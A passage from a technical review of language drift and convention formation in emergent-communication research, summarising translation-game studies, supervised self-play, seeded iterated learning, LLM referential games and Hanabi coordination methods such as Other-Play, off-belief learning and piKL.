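| **First agent frozen** | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| **Translation reward only** | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| **Plus visual grounding** | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| **Plus language model** | 21.6–25.1 | 26.9–27.7 |
| **Plus both** | 23.7–26.2 | 27.8–28.1 |

With the translation reward alone, the German score improved by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the" and then "table" six times, and the second agent's translation still correctly described an older man. One trained agent called children "punks" in 15 of the 35 captions whose correct English version contained the word "child". Nothing in the training texts linked the two words, so the agents must have invented this usage while practicing.

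The language-model reward mostly repaired the grammar, and the agent conveyed roughly as much of the original sentence as before. Lee and colleagues checked how often the agent used a word that appeared in the correct English sentence. With the language model, the share of articles and similar words it got right rose from 57% to 72%. Nouns rose only from 38% to 39% and verbs from 17% to 18%, while adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The agent also inserted stray quotation marks, because they are common in the language model's training text.

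Adding the photographs raised nouns to 43%, verbs to 26% and adjectives to 33%, and the researchers saw no more "punks". Grounding raised the overall English score only 1 to 2 points beyond the language model's effect, about as much as the scores varied between repeated runs, although a sentence-by-sentence test found the difference significant. Grounding without the language model barely improved the English. Neither addition hurt performance on the task. The German was better with both additions than with the translation reward alone, perhaps because they kept the agents from exploring so many possible codes.

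### What people understood

Lee and colleagues scored the messages by computer, while Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 answers from human listeners for each speaker in their cartoon game. All the speakers in the table below began as the same kind of captioning network, which describes a scene without considering the other scene in the pair. The percentages are for the harder pairs of scenes.

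| Speaker | Own listener | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| **Captioner, no reward** | 77% | 78% |
| **Reward only** | 82% | 62% |
| **Reward with KL penalty** | 79% | 69% |
| **Reward and captioning together** | 94% | 71% |
| **Reranking, direct score** | 92% | 81% |
| **Reranking, listener model** | 83% | 86% |

Training on reward made the captioner less useful to people. The KL penalty in the third row is an early form of anchoring to the original captioner. It nearly stopped the drift in form, raising the average log probability of the messages from −442 to about −12, but people still understood the speaker less well than the original captioner. The fourth speaker kept training on captions while it learned from reward, and the gap between its listener and people was 23 points.

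The last two speakers use reward-learned reranking. The researchers first train the captioner on human captions and freeze it. In each round, the captioner writes 20 candidate captions for the target, a small second network scores them, and the speaker sends one of them. Only the second network learns from reward, so reward affects which caption the speaker sends but not the captioner's language.

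One reranker scores each caption directly against the pair of scenes. The other uses its own model of a listener to estimate how likely the caption is to lead a listener to the target, then multiplies this by the captioner's score for how natural the caption is. This second reranker was the only speaker in the table that did significantly better with people than the captioner alone. It had one of the lower scores with its own listener, so a researcher who looked only at the scores between agents would have rejected it.

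Reranking can still let meaning and use drift, because the reward can favor a candidate that is wrong or that uses a word in a private sense. The reranker with the direct score produced the "tree" that meant "ground". The candidates also limit the method, because the captioner writes them without information about what they must distinguish. In the same game, people were right 97% of the time when they received a human caption chosen to distinguish the two scenes. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to do badly with a general language model, because its 20 suggestions might not fit the situation.

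They also tested freezing the listener, as in the negotiation study. They first trained it on captions chosen to distinguish the scenes, then used the frozen listener to provide the reward. People's accuracy rose from 69% to 75% with the KL-penalized speaker but fell from 71% to 68% with the speaker that practiced captions. A frozen listener can't adapt to the speaker to form a private code, but the speaker can still learn the listener's quirks.

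### Returning to human examples

The imitation updates that Lewis and colleagues mixed into their training are one case of a general method. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, named it supervised self-play and compared several schedules. The basic one works as follows:

1. Train the speaker and the listener on human examples until they stop improving on examples held back for testing.
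2. Make a set number of self-play updates, in which the agents practice together for reward.
3. Make a set number of updates on the human examples again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the scores settle.

The human examples have to come before self-play. Some researchers had hoped to let agents invent a language and translate it into English afterward. Lowe and colleagues tried both orders in a small game with ten objects and ten words, where the examples covered only four of the words. Agents that saw the examples first learned those four, and self-play then assigned the remaining words to the remaining objects. When agents invented a code first, the examples corrected the four words but left the others unchanged, so two words could now mean the same object and the agents no longer solved the game.

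Even a perfectly regular invented language helped less than examples did. In a larger version of the game, the researchers gave agents artificial languages that had exactly the structure of the target language but with the words shuffled. Agents that learned from these languages first needed three times as many examples afterward as agents that started with the examples.

Lowe and colleagues then trained agents to find an image among ten from an English description. Alternating imitation with self-play beat imitation alone, with either 1,000 or 10,000 human captions. Most rounds of self-play lowered the listener's score on human captions, and the next round of imitation raised it again, usually to a higher level than before. Agents that imitated once and then trained only by self-play did much worse than agents that alternated. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly, but the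 differences among the alternating schedules were small.

### Seeded iterated learning

Supervised self-play needs human examples throughout training, and agents can memorize them if the set is small. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal et al., 2020) uses human data only at the start. Its method borrows from a theory of how languages evolve, in which each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech. Regular patterns survive because a learner can pick them up from a few examples, while one-off oddities tend to disappear.

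In the translation game, the method goes through these steps:

1. Train both agents on human translations. These are the first students.
2. Copy the students to make teachers.
3. Let the teachers practice together for the translation reward, for 4,000 updates.
4. Have the first teacher translate French sentences into English.
5. Train the first student to imitate these translations, but only for 200 updates.
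6. Train the second student for 300 updates to translate the new English into German.
7. Start again from the second step with the updated students.

The teachers find better ways to do the task and drift a little, and the short imitation phase passes on more of the improvement than of the drift. Lu and colleagues checked the second part of this explanation and found that, in most generations, a language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to that of the teacher the student had just imitated.

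They compared the method with supervised self-play, adding the imitation loss, weighted by α, to the task loss at every step instead of alternating. The scores are again BLEU, from the point in training where each method's German was best.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| **Before joint training** | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| **First agent frozen** | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| **Reward only** | 14.5 | 27.1 |
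| **Supervised self-play, α = 0.1** | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| **Supervised self-play, α = 1** | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| **Supervised self-play, α = 5** | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| **Seeded iterated learning** | 29.4 | 28.3 |

Freezing the first agent keeps its English intact but lowers the German score by about 5 points. Supervised self-play doesn't lower the German score at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 5 the score is about 2.5 points lower than with training on reward alone. Seeded iterated learning has the highest German score and keeps the English at its starting level.

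The method must repeat the whole cycle of practice and imitation for every generation, and the length of each phase needs tuning, since teachers that practice too long drift before they teach. The protection also ends when the procedure stops. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway through and let the agents continue on reward alone, the English score immediately began to fall sharply. The English was also still poor. For "a man in a harness climbing a rock wall", the trained agent wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad".

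Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of translations. When participants also saw the French sentence, they preferred seeded iterated learning to supervised self-play 63% of the time, but with so few comparisons this could be chance. Without the French, participants tended to prefer the English the agents wrote before joint training. Joint training had taught the agents to convey more of the French sentence, but their English read somewhat less well.

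The same paper includes an unsuccessful KL penalty. The penalty in the agent-first order splits into two parts:

KL(agent ‖ English) = −(entropy of the agent) − E[log p_English(message)]

Entropy measures how random a policy is, and E is the average over the agent's own messages. Minimizing the divergence therefore rewards messages that look like English, as in Lee and colleagues' game, but it also rewards randomness. In the translation game, this scored worse than no constraint in both English and German, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the reward for randomness. When they removed that reward, both scores improved, but the agents still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning. Their model of English also didn't take the French sentence into account, so it could penalize bad English but not a fluent mistranslation.

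The divergence can also be taken in the other order, with the human data first. Because the entropy of the human data is fixed, minimizing this divergence is the same as training the agent to give high probability to human sentences, which is imitation learning. Adding this objective to the task reward gives supervised self-play.

Jacob and colleagues reduced drift by changing the tasks instead of the training. In their two-button game, they added a second speaker whose task reverses the pairing, so that the triangle now calls for blue. The same listener serves both speakers. If the two speakers start with the same habits, their errors push the listener in opposite directions and cancel. They prove that a listener that starts out obeying more than half the time then keeps the English meanings, whatever those habits are. The proof covers only agents with a single adjustable number each. They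 also tested the approach in a strategy game, where one network gives orders such as "attack with dragon" and another carries them out, choosing among as many as 10²⁴ possible actions per turn. Training on several versions of the game again reduced drift, and the agents needed less practice. The order-giving network could choose only among 500 common human instructions, so its grammar could not drift in any case.

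### Large language models playing together

The agents in these studies were small networks, and many of them had learned English from a few thousand examples. Since 2024, researchers have put large language models into the same games, usually without training them further. According to *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), a single Llama-3-70B model played both speaker and listener in the earliest such study. The paper also keeps its own models frozen, and improves their communication by changing the prompt that instructs them.

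In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tested four models that read both text and images. A speaker described one of ten pictures, and a listener running on the same model had to find it, over 300 rounds per condition. When GPT-4o could describe flags at length in ordinary English, it picked the right one 97% of the time. With a limit of one word, it was right 78% of the time, and it invented 46% of the words it used for flags, including "blorple" and "ragolay". For photographs it made compounds such as "Surfdog". At limits of two or three words, it almost never invented words.

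A model can invent words that its listener doesn't understand. Pixtral, a smaller model, invented 75% of the single words it used for flags and was right 9% of the time, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing.

The researchers then told GPT-4o to devise a concise language for the pictures. With descriptions of about ten characters, accuracy on flags was 89%, compared with 79% in ordinary English. This improvement appeared only when the listener knew about the new language. A listener that took the messages for ordinary English was right less often, by 10 to 15 percentage points for flags and 30 to 40 for pictures of simple geometric objects. The unaware listener was the same model as the speaker, so the comparison does not show how well a person would understand the messages.

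Without such instructions, models seem to stay close to ordinary English. People who repeatedly describe the same objects to each other use shorter and shorter descriptions. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers in which pairs of models did not shorten their messages, though they overtook pairs of people in accuracy and approached a perfect score. When the prompt told the models to shorten their descriptions, they did so and stayed accurate. Carmeli and colleagues mention a related study by Vaduguru and colleagues, in which models formed efficient conventions over repeated games if the procedure optimized both success and message length.

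*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) examined whether a player's partner affects the language they develop. People learned an artificial language for 27 pictures that varied in shape, color and number, then used it in a referential game. Thirty played in 15 human pairs, and another 15 each played with a language model. Pairs of models also played. According to Carmeli and colleagues' summary, all three kinds of pair developed vocabularies tied to the pictures, and the human-model pairs' conventions were closer to human ones than the model pairs' were. Because the players began with a made-up language, the results are better evidence of how a human partner shapes new conventions than of how old ones are lost.

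Conversations between models can change even when there is no game to win. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses the term "attractor states" for the recurring patterns that long exchanges settle into.

Most of these experiments use frozen models, whose language can change only through the prompt and the conversation so far, whereas in the studies of 2017 to 2021 reward changed the networks over thousands of updates. That GPT-4o keeps to English under a loose word limit is therefore weak evidence of what it would do after long training with a copy of itself. Reward does change the language of current models when it updates their weights, even when they have no partner. Sullivan and Koller (2026) found this in the reasoning that models write before they answer, in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*.

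## Private signals in Hanabi and training methods that avoid them without human data

The rules of Hanabi fix the form and literal meaning of every hint, so hints cannot become ungrammatical or false. Their use can still drift, because a true and legal hint can acquire a second meaning that only a partner from the same training run knows.

### How "blue" comes to mean "play your leftmost card"

*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that hints "blue" to make its partner play the leftmost card, even if the blue cards are elsewhere in the hand.

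Such a code can start from an accident, as in the two-convention game. Suppose Ann's untrained network picks hints almost at random, but its starting weights make her say "blue" slightly more often when Ben's leftmost card is playable. If Ben plays that card after hearing "blue", he succeeds slightly more often than after other hints, so training makes him do it more. Saying "blue" when that card is playable then helps the team, so training makes Ann do it more. The two habits strengthen each other until the code is fixed. If each of the five colors stands for a different position in the hand, there are 120 such codes, all equally good.

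The code also saves hints. Telling Ben literally that a card is a blue 3 takes two hints, one for color and one for rank, and each uses up a token. With the code, Ann can get a card played with one hint, even if that card is red. The only restriction is that Ben must hold a blue card somewhere, because otherwise Ann may not say "blue".

People also take more from a hint than its literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes partners who name a card's color only when the card is playable, so that "green" also means "play this". A newcomer might guess this, since there is an obvious reason to point out a useful card, but nothing about the word "blue" suggests the leftmost position. Signals can also build on one another. A player who doesn't play a card her partner has marked as playable may be signaling that something else is more urgent. Self-play can stack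 such signals to any depth, while people usually reason only a few levels deep.

### Self-play agents with unfamiliar partners

Bard and colleagues found that learning agents from separate runs scored barely above zero together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, repeated the test with a stronger self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder. They trained 12 agents, varying the network's design and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own copies and 2.52 with each other. One agent named a particular color to tell its partner to discard the first card, but a partner from another run took this as an instruction to play the second card.

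Yu and colleagues tested how closely such failures are related to differences in behavior. They trained 30 agents with three self-play methods and had every agent play with every other. For each pairing, they recorded how often the agent's training partner would have made the same move as the new partner. The correlation between this similarity and the pair's score was 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

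Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play with a self-play agent. They averaged 9.15 points, and 85% of the games ended because the pair lost all three lives. The average includes points for cards on the stacks in those games, which would score 0 under the standard rules. The same agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a good score with similar agents did not predict a good score with people.

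### The convention gap

Human partners and trained copies both use signals that go beyond the literal hint, so it helps to measure how much a player's success depends on them. That is the purpose of the comparison that Fukushima and colleagues made between predicted and actual failures, which they call the convention gap:

convention gap = average literal failure probability − observed failure rate

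The literal failure probability of a play is the share of all hands, consistent with the hints and the visible cards, in which the played card would not fit the stacks.

In the paper's worked example, a player knows from hints that one of her cards is red or blue and has rank 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card is playable if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. She can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in her partner's hand and the discard pile. She has no hints about her other cards.

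| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies she can see | Copies left | Playable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red 2** | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| **Red 3** | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| **Red 4** | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| **Red 5** | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| **Blue 2** | 2 | 1 (on the stack) | 1 | No |
| **Blue 3** | 2 | 2 (one on the stack) | 0 | No |
| **Blue 4** | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| **Blue 5** | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Eight copies are left and three of them are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If a player made 100 such plays and 20 failed, the gap would be 62.5 − 20 = 42.5 percentage points.

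Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to public records of games between people, to records of people playing with three rule-based agents, and to games they simulated between rule-based agents.

| Players | Plays | Literal prediction | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human pairs** | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| **People with AI partners** | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
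| **Pairs of rule-based agents** | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The rule-based agents have a gap near zero mostly because they avoid risk. In 82% of their plays, the literal information already guaranteed success, so the gap was zero whatever the partner meant.

Human players did better than they would have by relying only on what hints literally said. When they played a card, it failed 5.3% of the time, whereas the card in their hand with the lowest literal failure probability would have failed 15.6% of the time. The difference was especially clear for cards that no hint had pointed to. Human pairs rarely played these cards, but when they did, 22.3% failed, compared with a literal prediction of 68.5%. When people played such cards with AI partners, 84.3% failed, compared with a prediction of 72.2%. The people may have been reading signals that the agents had not sent.

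The gap also depended on the agent. It was +24.1 points with Full, which both chooses and interprets hints by reasoning about intent; +20.2 with Intentional, which only chooses them that way; and +6.2 with Outer, which does neither. Outer's hints contained the most literal information, ruling out 39% of possible cards against about 36% for the other two. But only 44% of the cards they pointed to were playable, compared with 57% for Full and 59% for Intentional.

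Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the game record, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal information those choices reveal. A partner who picks one of the other player's cards at random and names its color or rank meets the last condition. In about two million simulated plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

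If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap is evidence that the partner's choices conveyed something beyond their literal content. It does not measure how much they conveyed or prove that the players shared a convention. A simulated player that played whatever card was hinted reached a gap of +15.5 points with a partner that hinted playable cards. A larger gap also does not mean better play. Full's own plays had a gap of +16.9 points but failed 15.4% of the time, while Intentional and Outer almost never took a risk and almost never failed.

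The three groups of games also came from different places and kinds of players, so the differences between them may have other causes. Two of the 228 people who played with AI partners made 53% of the human plays in those games. When Fukushima and colleagues gave each participant equal weight, the gap fell from +16.4 to +14.6 points. Chat between partners during a game also can't be ruled out from the public Hanabi site's records.

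### Other-Play

Other-Play (Hu et al., 2020) prevents codes by shuffling the labels that a code would need. Hu and colleagues built it for zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents must work together the first time they are paired.

The paper illustrates the method with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine 1-point levers, because each agent plays with a copy of itself that always makes the same choice. Two agents from separate runs then match only one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11.

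Other-Play trains each agent with a copy whose labels have been shuffled at random. Only shuffles that leave the game unchanged are allowed. The nine levers that pay 1 are interchangeable, so a shuffle may swap them, but no shuffle can move the lever that pays 0.9. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

E[J(π, φ(π))]

where φ is a random shuffle, φ(π) is the same policy with its labels shuffled, J is the pair's expected score, and E is the average over all shuffles. An agent that always chooses the third lever now matches its partner one time in nine and earns 0.11. An agent that chooses the 0.9 lever always matches and earns 0.9. In 30 runs, Other-Play agents chose the 0.9 lever both with their own copies and with agents from other runs.

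Hu and colleagues prove that an agent's best reply to a partner that uses Other-Play is to use it too. The proof assumes that the players share no labels for the actions. People often share such labels, as when two friends who lose each other in New York both think of the same place to meet.

The colors in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player in every training game. Ann's "blue" hint may reach Ben as "green" in one game and "red" in the next. The cards change color along with the hint, so it still correctly identifies their color, but Ben cannot learn that "blue" means the leftmost card. The ranks are not interchangeable, since the stacks must run from 1 to 5, and Other-Play agents usually learn to name a card's rank to signal that it is playable.

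Adding Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder raised the average score between agents from different training runs from 2.52 to 15.32. In a version that also trained agents to predict which of their own cards were playable, Other-Play raised this average from 17.65 to 22.07. In every version, agents averaged about 24 when paired with copies of themselves.

Other-Play can still produce codes that do not depend on which color is named. One agent used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are shuffled. Yu and colleagues also found that adding Other-Play to three self-play methods, with ten runs of each version, lowered the average score between agents from different runs in all three cases, for example from 14.12 to 11.35 for the Simplified Action Decoder. Their training settings differed from those of Hu and colleagues, and the results varied considerably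 from pair to pair.

In the test with board game players, people averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, the same on 2 and lower on 3. This is good evidence that it was the better partner, although the sample was small.

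### Off-belief learning

Other-Play needs a list of the game's interchangeable labels. Off-belief learning (Hu et al., 2021) works without one and instead changes how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. At each turn, the agent assumes that all past moves came from a fixed policy, but that everyone will play well from now on.

Suppose the fixed policy picks moves at random. If a random player hints "blue", the hint identifies the blue cards, but the choice of hint conveys almost nothing else. An agent that interprets hints this way has no use for a private code. It can still give helpful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the literal information.

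The value of an action a to a player who has seen the history h is

Q(a | h) = Σ B(w | h) · V(w, a)

where the sum runs over the possible arrangements w of the hidden cards. B is the probability of each arrangement if the fixed policy had made all the past moves. V is the expected score if the player takes action a and everyone then follows the new policy. Training works as follows:

1. Choose the fixed policy, usually one that plays at random.
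2. Have it play many games, and train a network on them to guess a player's hidden cards from what she has seen.
3. Train the new policy by reinforcement learning. At each turn, draw a hidden hand from the network's guesses and simulate what would happen next if that hand were the real one.
4. To go up a level, use the new policy as the fixed policy and repeat.

In ordinary self-play, the meaning of a hint and what the partner learns depend on each other. Off-belief learning removes this circular dependence by interpreting past moves according to a policy that is fixed before the new policy starts training. Hu and colleagues prove that, in games where players take turns, the same fixed policy always leads to the same new policy. Separate runs should therefore agree, apart from training errors.

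A small game in the paper shows the difference. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob does not. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. If she does not end it, Bob can quit for half a point or guess the animal, which wins 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

Self-play agents use the light as a code. They earn 10 points with their own copies, but agents from separate runs earn 10 in about half of the pairings and lose 10 in the rest. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he would quit for half a point. Alice does better by removing the barrier, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 points with any partner who can tell a cat from a dog. Agents trained with off-belief learning in separate runs all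 learned to do this.

The table gives the Hanabi results by level. A level 1 agent interprets past moves as if they were random, a level 2 agent interprets them as if a level 1 agent had made them, and so on. The human imitator is a network trained to copy moves from recorded human games. The scores come from the 2021 paper, which covers four levels. The last three columns come from Fukushima and colleagues, who had one agent at each of five levels play 1,000 games with a copy of itself.

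| Level | Own copies | Other runs | Human imitator | Literal prediction | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| **2** | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| **3** | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| **4** | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| **5** | – | – | – | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

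Level 1 agents scored nearly 21 points with almost no conventions. They knew both the color and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. Higher-level agents made plays that were riskier judged by literal information alone, yet failed less often, so they were inferring more from their partners' choices. At every level, agents from separate training runs scored almost as well together as copies of the same agent did. Higher-level agents therefore use conventions, but these develop step by step from literal play, and separate runs arrive at nearly the same ones.

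Even level 1 was a much better partner for the human imitator, which scored 8.55 with an Other-Play agent and 0.83 with the Simplified Action Decoder. The gap for level 5 is close to the 26.2 points for human pairs, but level 5 may not use human conventions, because two groups can depend equally on unstated meaning and still use different signals.

A gap near zero can also hide misunderstandings. When a level-1 agent played with a level-5 agent, the gap for its own plays was +0.1 points overall. But on the few cards that no hint had pointed to, the gap was −19.5 points, so these plays failed much more often than the literal information predicted. Small positive gaps on the other cards offset this.

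### K-level reasoning and diverse partners

K-level reasoning comes from behavioral economics. Level 0 plays at random, and each higher level is the best response to the level below it. Unlike off-belief learning, k-level reasoning assumes that the partner will continue to play the lower level's policy.

This can make cooperation look pointless. In the game with the pet, a level-1 Alice expects Bob to choose at random among guessing cat, guessing dog and quitting. His choices are worth about 0.17 points on average, so she ends the game and takes her 1 point instead of giving up 5 points to show him the pet. At higher levels, the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment went straight to using the light as a code.

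Hu and colleagues' first attempt at k-level reasoning in Hanabi, in 2020, failed, with agents from separate runs averaging about 2 points together at level 5. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reported much higher scores after a change to the training schedule. Agents from separate runs averaged 17.17 points after training the levels one after another, and 22.14 after training them all at the same time. An agent trained with a finished partner learns that partner's quirks, but when all the levels train together the partner keeps changing, so its quirks are not worth learning.

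Cui and colleagues then trained one more agent to play well with all the levels. It averaged 23.29 with agents from other runs and 16.59 with the human imitator. Off-belief learning at level 4 did about as well with the imitator, scoring 16.00 in Cui and colleagues' paper and 16.76 in the original off-belief learning paper.

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners, so that it cannot depend on the habits of any one of them. Finding partners that really differ is difficult. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* trains each new partner to score well with its own copy and badly with the partners found so far. A partner might achieve this by sabotaging the game whenever it detects an unfamiliar partner. To discourage that, the method starts some games from positions reached by a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar pairs, and rewards the partner for playing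 well from there. In Overcooked, agents trained with this method did better with real users than human partners did.

Yu and colleagues vary the partner using less compute, by replacing a fifth of its moves with random ones near the end of self-play. This raised the average score when agents from different runs played together for all three of their self-play methods, from 7.70 to 11.38 in the best case.

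### What the rules of a game leave open

These methods use only the rules of the game, which do not determine the conventions people follow, so they cannot learn, for example, that the French drive on the right. In the example of the two drivers who each choose a side of the road, Other-Play would swap the labels "left" and "right" in half of the training games, so every policy would earn exactly 1/2. In k-level reasoning, the level-1 driver is trained with one who picks a side at random, and also earns 1/2 on either side. Off-belief learning guarantees a single answer only when players take turns. Hu and colleagues note that in a game with one simultaneous choice, it is the same as self-play and may settle on either side.

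Some human habits in Hanabi follow from the rules. For example, hinting cards that are ready to play is useful, and off-belief agents learn to do it. Other habits, such as playing the newest card in certain situations, have workable alternatives, and an agent can find out which one people use only by learning from them.

Even when a method produces the same conventions in every run, a partner may use different ones. Hu and colleagues paired their off-belief agents with two other trained agents, one that signaled playable cards mainly by color and one that did so mainly by rank. From level 1 to level 4, the score with the color agent rose from 13.21 to 21.78. The score with the rank agent rose from 10.83 to 15.99 at level 2, then fell to 14.46 by level 4 as the hierarchy moved toward signaling by color and away from signaling by rank.

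Hu and colleagues add that people adapt to a partner and introduce new conventions during a game, which off-belief learning does not capture. People also discard in ways that are easy for a partner to predict.

### Which partners people prefer

A good score does not guarantee that people like playing with an agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021), people played with two agents without knowing which was which. One was a learned agent trained with Other-Play to avoid arbitrary codes. The other was SmartBot, whose hand-written rules include common human conventions. The scores showed no statistically significant difference, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, players found the learned agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy,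 and disliked it even when the team scored well.

A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated each as a teammate. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, which shows that people do not dislike agents just because they are learned. Other-Play received low ratings, similar to SmartBot's. Any-Play, which trains agents to cope with diverse partners, also received low ratings.

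Other-Play and Any-Play scored highest of the eight when paired with agents from other training methods, at 16.4 and 16.1 points, while off-belief learning at level 4 scored 13.5. Those scores would have been a poor guide for choosing a partner for people. Across the agents, excluding one that played at random, people's ratings of the agents did not correlate significantly with these scores. The ratings correlated only weakly, at 0.20, with the score that the person and the agent achieved together.

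Participants could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed an agent playing a card, the agent had enough information to know the card would fail. Other-Play and Any-Play made such moves more often than most of the other agents, which may partly explain their low ratings. The study could not include piKL3, an agent that Hu and colleagues built with human data in 2022, because its creators had not released it.

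### A test with imitated human partners

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat exactly. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer a substitute. They trained artificial partners to play like people and put them on a server, where researchers can test their agents with them. Each team must register its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. The partners and most of the human data remain private so that nobody can train an agent specifically for the test.

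To build the two-player partners, Dizdarević and colleagues first trained networks to imitate 101,096 games from a public Hanabi site. These networks lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games played with copies of themselves. The researchers then trained them further in self-play, with a KL penalty for diverging from the imitating network, which cut that rate to 0.1% or less. The improved partners predicted the human player's exact move 63% of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the imitating networks. They also gave hints about as often as people do.

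Other teams may train on 1,858 of the two-player games. The table shows how the first agents scored.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| **Best response to an imitator** | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| **Trained with a varied population** | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| **Other-Play** | None | 13.91 | 19 |
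| **Imitator improved by anchored self-play** | 1,858 | 12.76 | 15 |
| **Self-play** | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| **Imitation only** | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning ranked first and used no human data. Other-Play's median score is 5 points above its mean, which suggests that it usually played reasonably well but sometimes lost all its points. Training with a varied population helped only a little. Its 144 partners were all taken from 36 self-play runs, at four stages of training.

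Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, without training it on Hanabi. It averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt described the human players' conventions. They had the resources for only 100 games per version, and much stronger language models have appeared since.

The amount of human data made a large difference. A best response to an imitator trained on the full collection of games averaged 22.59 points, 1.55 more than off-belief learning and almost as many as the artificial partners score with each other. With only 1,858 games, the same method scored lower than off-belief learning.

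The artificial partners had not yet been tested with people when the paper appeared. They also learned from a community that follows a written system of conventions, which casual players may not use. An agent that does well in the challenge has shown that it can play with a good imitation of that community's players.

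## piKL: search that is penalized for leaving human play

The artificial partners in that challenge trained under a KL penalty for departing from a network that imitates people. The same penalty can be applied after training, when an agent chooses its move. Many game-playing programs search before they move. They consider several candidate moves, estimate where each would lead, and prefer the best. Ordinary search ignores whether a person would play the move. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) added a penalty for moving away from human play and tested it in chess, Go and Diplomacy. Its algorithm for simultaneous moves is called piKL-hedge, which later papers shorten to piKL.

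piKL addresses a weakness of imitation, which is that networks trained to imitate experts usually play worse than the experts. The strongest of the Maia networks, which learned chess from players rated 1900 to 1999, plays below that level in all but the fastest games, where people have little time to think. Imitation picks up people's habits but misses much of their planning. Search can supply the planning, but it loses the habits when used without imitation.

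### The objective and its solution

In the simplest case, one agent chooses among several actions, and search has estimated the value Q(a) of each. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value of

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

The first term is the expected reward. In the second, τ is the anchor policy, usually a network that imitates people, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from it. With λ = 0.1, moving one nat away from the anchor is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.1. Because λ is in units of reward, a value that is large in a game worth one point may be tiny in a game worth 25.

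KL penalties for departing from human play were used before piKL. AlphaStar, which reached expert level at the video game StarCraft II, trained by self-play under such a penalty. The penalty helped it explore and kept its strategies diverse. In piKL, Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty during search to make the agent's play resemble people's.

The best policy has an exact formula, which follows in four steps:

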